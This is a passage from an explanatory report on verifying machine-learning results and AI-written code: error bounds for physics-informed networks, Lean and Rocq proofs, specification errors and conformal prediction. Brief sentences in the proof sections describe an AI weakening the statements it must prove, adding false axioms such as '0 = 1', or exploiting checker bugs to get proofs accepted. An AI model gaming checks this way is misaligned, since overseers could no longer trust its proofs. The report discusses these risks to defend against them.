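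The training loss only samples the integral that defines the norm ‖R‖. Haugen and colleagues get a guaranteed upper limit by dividing space and time into box-shaped cells. They evaluate R at the centre of each cell and add the most that R can change between the centre and the edge. Suppose R is 0.001 at the centre of a one-dimensional cell that extends 0.001 to either side, and its slope in the cell never exceeds 0.5. Then R cannot exceed 0.0015 anywhere in the cell. With this midpoint rule, halving the cell width roughly halves the overestimate. A second rule also uses the gradient at the centre and a limit on the second derivatives, and halving the cell width cuts its overestimate to about a quarter. For the starting mismatch of the three-dimensional heat network, the midpoint rule gave a limit of 0.0064 and the gradient rule gave 0.000064.

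The gradient rule is demanding because R already contains second derivatives of the network, so the algorithm has to bound derivatives up to the fourth order over whole cells. It computes them at each cell's centre, then uses the chain rule and the absolute values of the weights to bound how much each layer's values and derivatives can change within the cell. This resembles the bound propagation that verifiers use for ReLU networks, but it also tracks derivatives. ReLU has a kink, so the method uses tanh, a smooth activation function whose derivatives have simple explicit bounds.

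The local algorithm takes one trained network and a tolerance. It computes the total bound and returns "yes" if this is below the tolerance. Otherwise it halves all the cells and tries again. Haugen and colleagues prove that the computed bound converges to the exact value of the right-hand side of the estimate, so the algorithm halts whenever that value is below the tolerance. It never returns "no", and it runs forever if the right-hand side is not below the tolerance, even when the true error is. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm is therefore sound but incomplete.

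A global version takes a sequence of networks, such as successive stages of training, and checks all of them in turn on ever finer cells. It always halts if some networks in the sequence come arbitrarily close to the true solution, including its first and second derivatives, but training is not guaranteed to produce such a sequence.

Haugen and colleagues trained ordinary PINNs with two to four hidden layers and obtained these results:

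| Equation | Space dimensions | Cells for the residual | ‖R‖, estimated | ‖R‖, guaranteed limit | Total error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1 | 250,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0051 |
| Heat | 2 | 67.5 million | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0037 |
| Heat | 3 | 500 million, then refined | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 0.0056 |
| Wave | 1 | 250,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.028 |
| Wave | 2 | 67.5 million | 0.0067 | 0.0070 | 0.026 |
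| Wave | 3 | 1 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0107 | 0.040 |

In three dimensions the cells are still rather coarse. Even with a billion cells, the guaranteed limit for the wave residual is 3.6 times the estimate. Halving every cell would multiply their number by 16, so for the heat equation the program split only the worst cells, in up to two rounds.

For an engineer who needs to bound only the root-mean-square temperature error, the proof gives a tighter bound than the table. At any moment, that error is at most ‖g − v₀‖ + ‖R‖/√(κλ₁). For the three-dimensional heat network, this bound is about 0.0012, while the starting temperature has a root-mean-square value of 0.35. But in three dimensions, neither this bound nor the table's limits the error at a single point. A large error in a narrow hot spot could add almost nothing to the average, which is a serious gap if the engineer needs to know a peak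 temperature.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic. Haugen and colleagues describe no allowance for rounding, either in evaluating the network or in summing over half a billion cells. In 64-bit arithmetic the rounding error is very probably much smaller than 0.005, but without a proven allowance for it, the reported figures are not quite strictly proven.

### Why the check comes after training

A guarantee before training would be more convenient. Theorists have shown that accurate networks exist for many equations, and have bounded the error of networks that minimise the loss. Haugen and colleagues object that these results don't apply to the network that training produces. One reason they give is that finding a minimiser can be impossible for any algorithm, according to theorems by Bastounis, Hansen and other mathematicians.

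The theorems concern standard convex optimisation problems, including linear programming and LASSO, a regression method that favours few non-zero coefficients. The algorithm can read the input numbers to any finite number of digits, but never has all the digits. For certain classes of these problems, some algorithm can always find a point within a chosen distance of a true minimiser if that distance is above a threshold. Below the threshold, no algorithm can do this for every problem in the class, and no randomised algorithm can do it with a probability above one half.

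This can happen, for example, when an algorithm has to find the x between 0 and 1 that minimises ax. The answer is 0 if a is positive, 1 if a is negative, and any x in that range if a is zero. If the algorithm reads only zeros in the digits of a, it has to stop at some point because a may be zero, but the next digit could still make a slightly positive or slightly negative. The answer x = 0.5 is always within 0.5 of a minimiser, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error.

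These theorems rule out a single algorithm that handles every problem in a class, but they do not show that training must fail on a particular heat equation. They also concern the position of the minimiser, not the size of the loss. In the example, x = 0.5 gives very nearly the lowest possible value of ax whenever a is tiny. Haugen and colleagues state that the same phenomenon occurs in the non-convex problem of training a network. Their own training runs still achieved a small residual, and an engineer needs that rather than the best possible network. A simpler, practical reason to check afterwards is that training can stop at a poor solution, as it did on the logistic equation, and nobody can predict when this will happen.

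### A better constant, and bounds from below

In 2022 Hillebrecht and Unger published one of the first rigorous schemes for certifying physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which covered the heat, transport and Navier–Stokes equations. In 2023 another group published an efficient way to bound the residual over the whole domain. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) improves on earlier error bounds for ordinary differential equations. Those earlier bounds can grow like e^{Lt}, where L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the equation's right-hand side f changes per unit of distance between its inputs.

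This is often far too cautious, because L counts every kind of motion. Consider two points on a spinning disc. Both move fast and in different directions, so L is large, but the distance between them stays the same. Huseynov and colleagues therefore use a one-sided constant μ, which satisfies

(f(u) − f(v)) · (u − v) ≤ μ‖u − v‖²

and measures only how fast two solutions can move apart. For a linear system with matrix A, the best μ is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, and it can be negative.

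In one example, the solution spirals outwards, with L about 20 and μ = 0.35. At the final time, the network's true error was 0.00057, the bound based on μ was 0.023, and the bound based on L was 57 million. Adding the μ bound to the training loss gave a final error of 0.00057, compared with 0.0044 after ordinary further training. Adding the L bound instead made the result worse, with an error of 0.0098.

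The same paper derives lower bounds, which can prove that a network is not accurate enough. For a nonlinear system that combines growth with rotation, the true final error was 0.039, and the bounds were 0.033 and 0.060. This lower bound depends on a nonzero initial error, so it is zero for a network with the starting value built in. For linear systems, Huseynov and colleagues avoid this problem by using the exact formula for e(t), including the sign of the residual, and computing one component of the error at a time. In a system of 96 equations, their lower bound was two thirds of the true error. The upper bound was about 5,500 times the true error, though still only 0.000065.

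For nonlinear equations, the constants must be valid throughout a region that contains both the network's solution and the unknown true solution. The limit on the residual must also hold at every moment, not just at sampled ones. Huseynov and colleagues describe one step of their calculation as only "conditionally rigorous" when its inputs come from samples.

### Two curves that enclose the solution

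Tanaka and Yatabe remove that condition and also account for rounding error. After training an approximate solution, they train two more networks to produce a curve just below it and a curve just above it. The upper curve has to start no lower than the true solution and satisfy ū′ ≥ f(t, ū) at every moment. The lower curve has to satisfy the opposite inequalities. If the true solution reached the upper curve, the upper curve's slope at that point would be at least as large as the solution's, so the solution could not cross it.

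A program then checks the inequalities with interval arithmetic, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. It starts with about 100 time intervals, halves any that remain undecided, and rejects the curves if it finds a violation. Training the two curves takes 3 to 15 minutes, and the check takes a few seconds. A successful check also proves that a solution exists between the curves.

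For the logistic equation, the researchers varied the maximum distance allowed between the approximate solution and each curve. At 1/64, the check succeeded in 98 to 100% of trials after the longest training. At 1/128 it succeeded in 13 to 25%, and at 1/256 it never did. The sharp drop suggests that the approximate solution was off by between 1/256 and 1/128.

The researchers also proved lower and upper bounds on the time at which a solution becomes infinite. The solution of u′ = t² + u², with u(0) = 0, blows up shortly after t = 2. They wrote u = φ/(2 − t), trained networks for the much better-behaved function φ, and proved that u is still finite at t = 1.9375 and at least 14.893 there. From then on, u grows at least as fast as the solution of y′ = y² that starts at 14.893, which blows up after another 1/14.893 units of time. The blow-up of u therefore occurs between t = 1.9375 and t = 2.005.

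Each of the three test problems is a single first-order ordinary differential equation. The crossing argument needs extra conditions for systems of equations, and Tanaka and Yatabe leave other classes of equation to future work.

### Irregular shapes

The heat and wave calculations use box-shaped cells, but few engineering parts are box-shaped. *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) bounds the error on complicated shapes, using only the approximate solution's values at chosen points. It also uses a different measure of the residual, because the residual's root-mean-square size can be misleading.

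If a network solves −u″ = f on the unit interval, with u = 0 at both ends, and its error is 0.0001 sin(100πx), the slope of the error has a root-mean-square value of 0.022. The residual r contains the error's second derivative, so its root-mean-square value is 7. The stability constant here is 1/π, which gives a bound of 2.2 on the slope error, 100 times too high. Ernst and colleagues instead measure the residual in the dual norm, which is the largest value of ∫ r·w over all test functions w that are zero on the boundary and whose slope has norm 1. This norm gives less weight to rapid oscillations, and here it equals 7/(100π) = 0.022, exactly the slope error. In more general diffusion problems, the stability constant for the dual norm is 1/a₀, where a₀ is the lowest conductivity in the part.

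Finding the largest value over infinitely many test functions means solving another equation on the complicated shape, which the engineer wanted to avoid. Ernst and colleagues therefore enclose the part in a simple shape, such as a box, and place another simple shape inside the part. Any test function on the part becomes a test function on the box if it is set to zero outside the part. The box therefore has at least as many test functions as the part and yields an upper bound on the largest value. The inner shape has fewer, so it yields a lower bound. Fast solvers exist for both simple shapes.

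To use the box, the method has to extend the residual beyond the part. Every valid extension gives an upper bound, but computing the tightest one exactly would require the part's full geometry, so the method approximates it. The solver on the box also uses a finite set of test functions, which can only lower the computed norm, so a strict upper bound must also allow for this.

### Equations for control

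Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to show that a system x′ = f(x) returns to rest. A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like quantity that falls along every path of the system. Engineers can find V by solving the partial differential equation ∇V · f = −ω, where ω is a chosen function that is positive everywhere except at the rest point. V(x) is then the integral of ω over time along the path from x to rest.

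Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, proves that an approximation V̂ differs from the solution V by at most εV if its residual r satisfies |r(x)| ≤ εω(x), with ε below 1, throughout a region that no path leaves. The bound holds because V(x) is ω accumulated along the path from x, and the error at x is the residual accumulated along the same path.

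A fixed limit on the residual would not be enough, because the path takes infinitely long to reach the rest point. Liu gives the example x′ = −x with ω = x² and a residual of δ ln 2/|ln|x||. For |x| below ½, the residual never exceeds δ, however small δ is. But along a path it decreases only like 1/t, so its total over time is infinite.

A similar condition bounds the error for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, whose solution is the lowest achievable cost of controlling a system from each starting state. With ε = 0.05, the network's estimate of that cost is within 5% of the true value, and the cost of using the controller derived from it is at most 10.5% above the lowest achievable. If r ≤ εω holds, V̂ is itself a valid Lyapunov function and so proves stability, even if it is far above V.

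### Where the bounds run out

All these bounds limit how far the network's solution can be from the exact solution of an equation, not from the behaviour of a real object. The stability constant can also be unknown, or too large for the bound to be useful. In the heat estimate, reducing κ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises β in one dimension from 4.8 to about 330. In the corresponding wave estimate with c = 1, the factor multiplying the residual rises from 3.3 for one unit of time to about 120 for 100 units.

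Nonlinear equations are harder because the constant depends on the solution. In turbulent flow, small differences grow exponentially, so a bound on the exact flow soon becomes as useless as the bound of 11 above. None of the five works certifies a turbulent flow. No single constant could cover all three-dimensional flows, because OpenAI proved in 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. Researchers can still study individual solutions, and Haugen and colleagues cite an example from 2026. Ganeshram and colleagues used PINNs to compute a candidate blow-up solution of the related Euler equations, then computed interval bounds on its derivatives and residuals.

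Each extra input multiplies the number of cells in a grid, just as it multiplies the number of boxes when a verifier's input range is divided. Adding five design parameters with ten slices each would multiply the three-dimensional heat network's 500 million cells by 100,000. The system of 96 equations did not have this problem because the calculation followed a single path through time and needed no grid over the 96 unknowns.

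The heat bounds apply to one material and one starting temperature, whereas a surrogate model that covers a family of designs produces a new field for every bracket. Engineers can check each field afterwards, as Dovelos did for the electrode problem, but the check takes up some of the time that the surrogate saved. They also need to know the equation and evaluate the residual throughout the part. The bracket network that returns only a peak stress of 180 MPa gives them no field to put into the equations of elasticity, so they cannot calculate a residual or bound it.

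## What does a machine-checked proof show about AI-written code and designs?

A machine-checked proof shows that code or a design satisfies its specification. An AI system can write a program together with a proof, and a much smaller program, the checker, then accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker is sound, it never accepts a proof of a false statement, so the guarantee does not depend on the AI's reliability. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best things to ask a language model to write, because the checker rejects any hallucinated step and the AI has to try again.

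With ordinary tests, the share of passing programs that are wrong depends on how often the AI writes correct ones. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 1% of the incorrect ones. If the AI writes correct programs half the time, about 1% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it succeeds only once in 100 attempts, about half of those that pass are wrong. With a sound checker, both figures are zero, and a less reliable AI only takes longer to produce a program that passes.

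Engineers can check some designs in the same way without logic software. Suppose an AI proposes hanging a 30-kilonewton (kN) load from the middle of a stiff bar held up by three identical, equally spaced rods, each able to carry 12 kN. As evidence, it supplies a force of 10 kN for each rod. A short program confirms that these forces balance the load and that none exceeds 12 kN. The lower-bound theorem of plasticity then guarantees that the rods will hold, even if the real forces divide differently, provided an overloaded rod stretches without losing strength. A gate that rejects a generated wing spar with the wrong dimensions is a simpler checker of the same kind.

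### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which people or AI systems write programs, state properties of them and prove those properties. In a toy version of the software for a test rig, an operator requests a load, and the program sends the actuator either the request or the rated limit, whichever is smaller:

```
def command (request limit : Nat) : Nat := min request limit

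theorem command_safe (request limit : Nat) :
    command request limit ≤ limit :=
  Nat.min_le_right request limit
```

The first line is the program. `Nat` stands for the whole numbers from zero up. The next two lines state that the command never exceeds the limit. The last line proves this by applying a library theorem, that min a b ≤ b for all whole numbers a and b, to the request and the limit.

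Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof resembles checking that a program never passes text where it needs a number. Lean's kernel does this check. It substitutes `request` and `limit` for a and b in the cited theorem, min a b ≤ b, and gets `min request limit ≤ limit`. It then replaces `command` in the theorem being proved with its definition and gets the same formula, so it accepts the proof. If an AI had cited min a b ≤ a instead, the substitution would have given `min request limit ≤ request`, and the kernel would have rejected the proof because the formulas don't match.

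Long proofs consist of the same kind of step as short ones. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. People don't have to read the proof, because Lean checks it, but they do have to read the theorem's statement, which fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Specifications of engineering software, which people also have to read, are rarely that short.

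### What an engineer still has to trust

Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explains in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean is a large piece of code but only its kernel has to be right. Users can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have been formally verified. A flaw that no human would hit by accident matters more when an AI tries millions of times to get a proof accepted. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now consider the possibility of an exploited kernel bug when they discuss new Lean proofs.

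A proof also depends on its axioms. Lean's mathematical library uses three standard ones, but any file can add more. An AI that adds "0 = 1" as an axiom can prove anything, including that the bracket is safe. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof uses `sorry`. The tool Comparator also checks that the AI proved the statement a person had approved, using only permitted axioms.

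The theorem about `command` concerns a definition in Lean, but the rig runs machine code. If the compiler makes a mistake in translating the definition, the rig can exceed its limit even though the theorem is true. Engineers can use a formally verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, or prove the property of the machine code directly. Direct proofs need a formal model of the processor's instructions, and if that model contains an error, the theorem does not describe the real processor. The hardware that checks the proof and the hardware that runs the program must also work correctly.

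The remaining item is the specification, which no checker can compare with what the engineer wanted.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published the largest application of this method to existing software so far (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude proved properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software generated inputs to try to make it crash. Programmers had already written small test programs that pass an arbitrary input to a library, and the researchers turned what those tests check for into a specification.

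EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error, such as writing outside its own memory. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

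The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recall that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took experts years to verify. But the seL4 theorem is much stronger, because it establishes that the code does exactly what its specification describes. A library can satisfy the no-crash property and still return nonsense.

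Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where a library needed a fix, the theorem applies to the fixed code, not the copies already installed. Some targets remained unproved, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try.

The theorems assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in, running on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Most people also use a different system library, glibc. An engineer who installs one of the 123 libraries on an office computer therefore benefits from the bug fixes but runs machine code that the theorems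 do not cover.

Leip's team is working on that case. It has proved a property of a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it to its exit. One difficulty is that glibc uses routines highly optimised for particular processors, even for tasks that a simple routine could do. On the team's processor, the glibc routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions. The equivalent in musl, the simpler library in Anthropic's study, has 14 on RISC-V. The theorem assumes the specific processor in the team's development machine, a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference.

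*AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind paper (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), reports proofs of more demanding properties for the machine code of the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. A person guides the AI agent that writes the specifications, and other agents then search for proofs on their own. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is 1/250 the length of the proofs, but three times the length of seL4's C code.

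### Why no checker settles every program

A target that Claude could not prove may still be free of crashes, and no tool can settle every such case. Suppose a program D could decide, for every rig controller, whether it ever commands more than 10,000 units. Take any program P and build a controller that first runs P with the rig disconnected and then commands 20,000. This controller breaks the limit if and only if P finishes. D could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. For such a property, no checker is both sound and complete over all programs.

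This limits the search for a proof but not the checking of a finished one, which always ends. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory and implies nothing about any particular program. A computer with fixed memory has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, though there are far too many to do so in practice. The theorem does not apply to the ReLU networks discussed earlier because they contain no loops. Programmers of safety-critical controllers often use only loops with a fixed maximum length, partly because this makes proofs easier.

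### A theorem about numerical error

A program that calculates stress can return a tenth of the true value and still exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such mistakes, called logic bugs, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For engineering code, the useful theorem is therefore one about the accuracy of the results.

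Boldo, Clément, Filliâtre and colleagues proved such a theorem by hand, long before AI could help, in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2013). Their C program solves the one-dimensional wave equation, ∂²p/∂t² = c²∂²p/∂x², with both ends fixed. It computes the value at grid point i and time step k + 1 from the two previous steps:

pᵢᵏ⁺¹ = 2pᵢᵏ − pᵢᵏ⁻¹ + a(pᵢ₊₁ᵏ − 2pᵢᵏ + pᵢ₋₁ᵏ), with a = (cΔt/Δx)².

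The theorem bounds two errors. One is the method error, the difference between the true solution and what this formula would give in exact arithmetic. If cΔt/Δx stays below 1 by a fixed margin and the steps are small enough, the L² norm of this error over the grid is at most C(Δx² + Δt²) at every time step. Halving both step sizes cuts the bound to a quarter. The proof establishes this rate for every case that meets the assumptions, while a test with a manufactured solution gives evidence of it for the cases tested.

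The rounding error is the difference between exact arithmetic and the 64-bit arithmetic of the program. For solutions no larger than 1 in size, it is at most

78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2)

at every grid point. After 1,000 steps that is less than 0.00000001. Simple interval reasoning would give a bound that grows exponentially with the number of steps, because it misses the way in which rounding errors cancel. Boldo and colleagues had to track how each one spreads through the grid.

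The constant C depends on the derivatives of the true solution, and the proof assumes that a smooth enough solution exists. An engineer who cannot bound those derivatives knows how fast the error falls but not how large it is. The a posteriori bounds for neural networks give a numerical limit on the error of one solution, but no rate. The theorem is also about C source code, so it applies to the compiled program only if the compiler keeps the additions in the written order.

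### When the specification is wrong

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) why a correct program may still fail its users. A requirement is about the world, but a program controls only the signals it sends. A specification S therefore meets a requirement R only together with facts K about the world:

K and S together imply R.

For the test rig, R is that the actuator never pulls on the bracket with more than 10 kN. S is that the number sent to the actuator never exceeds 10,000, which follows from `command_safe` with the limit set to 10,000. K is that the actuator applies one newton for each unit.

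Now suppose the actuator interprets the number as pounds-force. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so a command of 10,000 produces 44.5 kN, more than four times the permitted load. The theorem is still true, and the kernel correctly accepted it. No further proof about `command` can reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in K. Finding it requires reading the actuator's manual or measuring the force. In 1988, James Fetzer argued more generally that no proof about a program can guarantee what a physical machine will do.

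Proofs can also leave gaps inside the software. In October 2025, the company Succinct Labs announced the formal verification of all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The system still had a bug. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the proofs established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they proved and what they proved them about.

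### Has the difficulty moved to specifications?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream, and that the challenge would then be defining the specification. Eleven months later, Keles finds it hard to deny that AI has made formal verification mainstream. People now disagree about how much the challenge of defining the specification matters, since AI can write specifications too.

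Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the company Runtime Verification, argue that AI is unlikely to get specifications right on its own. Their employer stands to benefit from this conclusion because it sells verification expertise, but their figures come from academic benchmarks. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that keeps copies of the database Etcd in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the algorithm's original paper. That model passed every check but bore little relation to Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real code. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

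Another of their examples is the deliberately false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45. An AI translator turned the step into a Lean theorem in which x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In the same way, one can prove that every bracket with walls both thinner than 4 mm and thicker than 6 mm can carry any load, because no such bracket can exist.

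These results are compatible with the success on the 123 libraries because "does not crash" means the same for every program, and the fuzz tests had already settled the details. "Returns the right stress" has no such ready-made specification. Rewarding an AI for finished proofs also encourages it to weaken the statement it has to prove. DeepMind prevents this by having a person approve the statement before the search begins.

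Engineers have several ways to check a specification, and each misses something:

- They can ask the tool for one example that satisfies all the assumptions. This exposes the impossible 3ˣ = 5, but not a conclusion that is too weak.
- They can break the program on purpose and see whether the proof still goes through. If a stress routine that always returns zero satisfies "the stress is below 250 MPa", the specification is too weak. This finds only the kinds of mistake that somebody thinks of planting.
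- They can run a formal model and the real program on the same inputs. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal version of the language's rules. OpenNET reports that it agreed with the standard interpreter on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the disagreements were known edge cases. New engineering code often has no such reference to compare with.
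- They can ask another AI to judge the specification. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

AI can also propose properties and test them. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers what should always be true of a piece of code and then searches for inputs that make it false. The agent found bugs in NumPy and SciPy, two libraries that much engineering software depends on, but people had to validate its findings extensively.

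*Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (Twist, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking relations between several runs when nobody knows the right answer. In linear elasticity, for instance, doubling the load must double the stress. A program that reads the load in the wrong unit still passes that test. The paper also describes an AI agent that reproduced a published accuracy of about 0.89 using a different procedure on a different subset of the data. A specification that covered only the final number would have accepted the agent's work.

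Programmers can prevent some unit errors by attaching a unit to every number, so that the compiler rejects code that adds newtons to pounds-force. In the test rig, however, the program handles newtons correctly throughout. The actuator misreads the value, and only a manual or a load cell can reveal the error.

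## What can test data guarantee about the next prediction?

The bracket network returns only a peak stress, so engineers cannot check its answer against the equations of elasticity. They can still compare its predictions for a few hundred test brackets with peak stresses calculated by a finite-element program. If these are a random sample of the brackets the network will be used on, engineers can use the test errors to bound how often it will be wrong, without knowing how it works. This bound applies to the population of brackets as a whole, not to each bracket in it.

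### Tests without a failure

Suppose a prediction fails if it is more than 10 MPa from the finite-element result, and the network fails on an unknown share p of the population. The probability that k independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is greater than 1 − δ^(1/k), that probability is less than δ. After k tests without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

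p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/k).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), showing that the failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 tests with no failures, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. The bound after k tests with no failures is about 3/k, so showing a rate of at most one in a billion would take about three billion tests. An engineer who wants to allow for one failure needs 473 tests to show the 1% limit, and must choose that plan before testing starts.

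The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. A network that fails on more than 1% of brackets has less than a one in 20 chance of passing all 299 tests. But if a team trains 20 such networks and gives each its own 299 tests, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. A team that reports only the network that passed has therefore not shown with 95% confidence that the network fails on at most 1% of brackets.

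The tests also have to be independent. In the bracket benchmark described earlier, each shape appears under three loads. If the network handles each shape either well under all three loads or badly under all three, 299 cases without a failure amount to only about 100 independent tests, which support a claim that the failure rate is at most 3%.

### Intervals from calibration errors

For a pass-or-fail test, the engineer has to choose the 10 MPa tolerance in advance. In conformal prediction, the engineer instead chooses how often an interval should contain the true value, and the data determine how wide it has to be. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

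1. Train the network, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run the finite-element program on n new brackets, the calibration set, and record the size of each prediction error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. Let q be the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and 1 − α is the target coverage.
4. For each new bracket, report the interval f(x) ± q.

With 99 calibration brackets and a target of 90%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest error sets the interval. If that error is 8 MPa, the prediction of 180 MPa becomes an interval from 172 to 188 MPa.

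The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration brackets and the new one is equally likely. If no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the finite-element stress exactly when the new error has rank 90 or below, which has probability 90/100. For other targets and sample sizes, rounding can make k/(n + 1) exceed the target, but by less than 1/(n + 1). For 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the general theorem therefore guarantees coverage between 90 and 91% when there are no ties, and ties can only raise it.

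The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the network. Even the useless network that predicts 180 MPa for every bracket gets valid intervals, but they are so wide that anyone could see the network is poor. For 99% coverage, an engineer needs at least 99 calibration brackets, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the interval is infinite.

Coverage also does not indicate how large the misses are. The ten brackets in 100 whose stresses fall outside the interval could miss it by 1 MPa or by 100 MPa. For a strength check, the engineer can at least focus on the dangerous case, where the stress is higher than predicted, by sorting the signed errors y − f(x) and reporting only an upper limit on the stress.

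The promised 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. Coverage varies between sets, and for sets of 99 it follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) calculates that about 46% of calibration sets of 100 give a coverage below 90%, and about 10% give less than 86%.

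They remedy this by choosing k so that the coverage of this one predictor reaches a minimum with a stated confidence. For at least 90% coverage at 95% confidence, an engineer with 99 errors would use the 95th smallest instead of the 90th. The intervals become wider, but the guarantee now applies to the predictor the engineer has. The same formula, applied to the largest of 299 errors, gives 99% coverage at 95% confidence, which is the zero-failure bound again. Engineers who can run more simulations need the correction less. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92%.

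### What average coverage hides

Suppose 5% of the brackets have thin walls and the network's intervals miss the right value for all of them. If the intervals contain the right value for 94.7% of the other brackets, the overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.947, or about 90%. The guarantee holds even though every interval for a thin-walled bracket is wrong. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the medical equivalent, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients but for none under 25.

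Engineers would prefer 90% coverage for each design, but Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible population. If the inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. This is because no calibration bracket has exactly the same wall thickness as the new one, so without further assumptions the stress could jump at that thickness.

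Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals that cover 99.5% of the whole population, because a group that size with more than 5% misses would by itself push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. They prove that no method can do essentially better, so the intervals have to be very wide.

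These theorems apply to someone who assumes nothing about the population. An engineer usually knows something, for instance that stress changes smoothly with wall thickness over a certain range, and can use it in a separate argument. The engineer can also name the important groups in advance and calibrate each one separately, if each has enough data. Among 99 randomly chosen brackets, only about five have thin walls, and a finite 90% interval needs at least nine, so the engineer has to simulate more thin-walled brackets. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe the same shortage in aircraft design, where engineers want separate error estimates for regions of the airframe where data are costly and sparse.

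Groups can also overlap, such as thin-walled brackets and brackets under sideways load. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers this case, but the deviation it permits from the target is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. The permitted deviation for a group that makes up 5% of the population is 20 times that for the whole population. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) covers changes in the mix of inputs. The engineer specifies a class of possible changes, such as a shift towards thicker walls, and the method achieves its target under all of them, but this is not guaranteed for changes outside that class.

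### Intervals that depend on a model

Split conformal prediction with plain errors gives every bracket an interval of the same width. Other methods try to estimate which predictions are uncertain:

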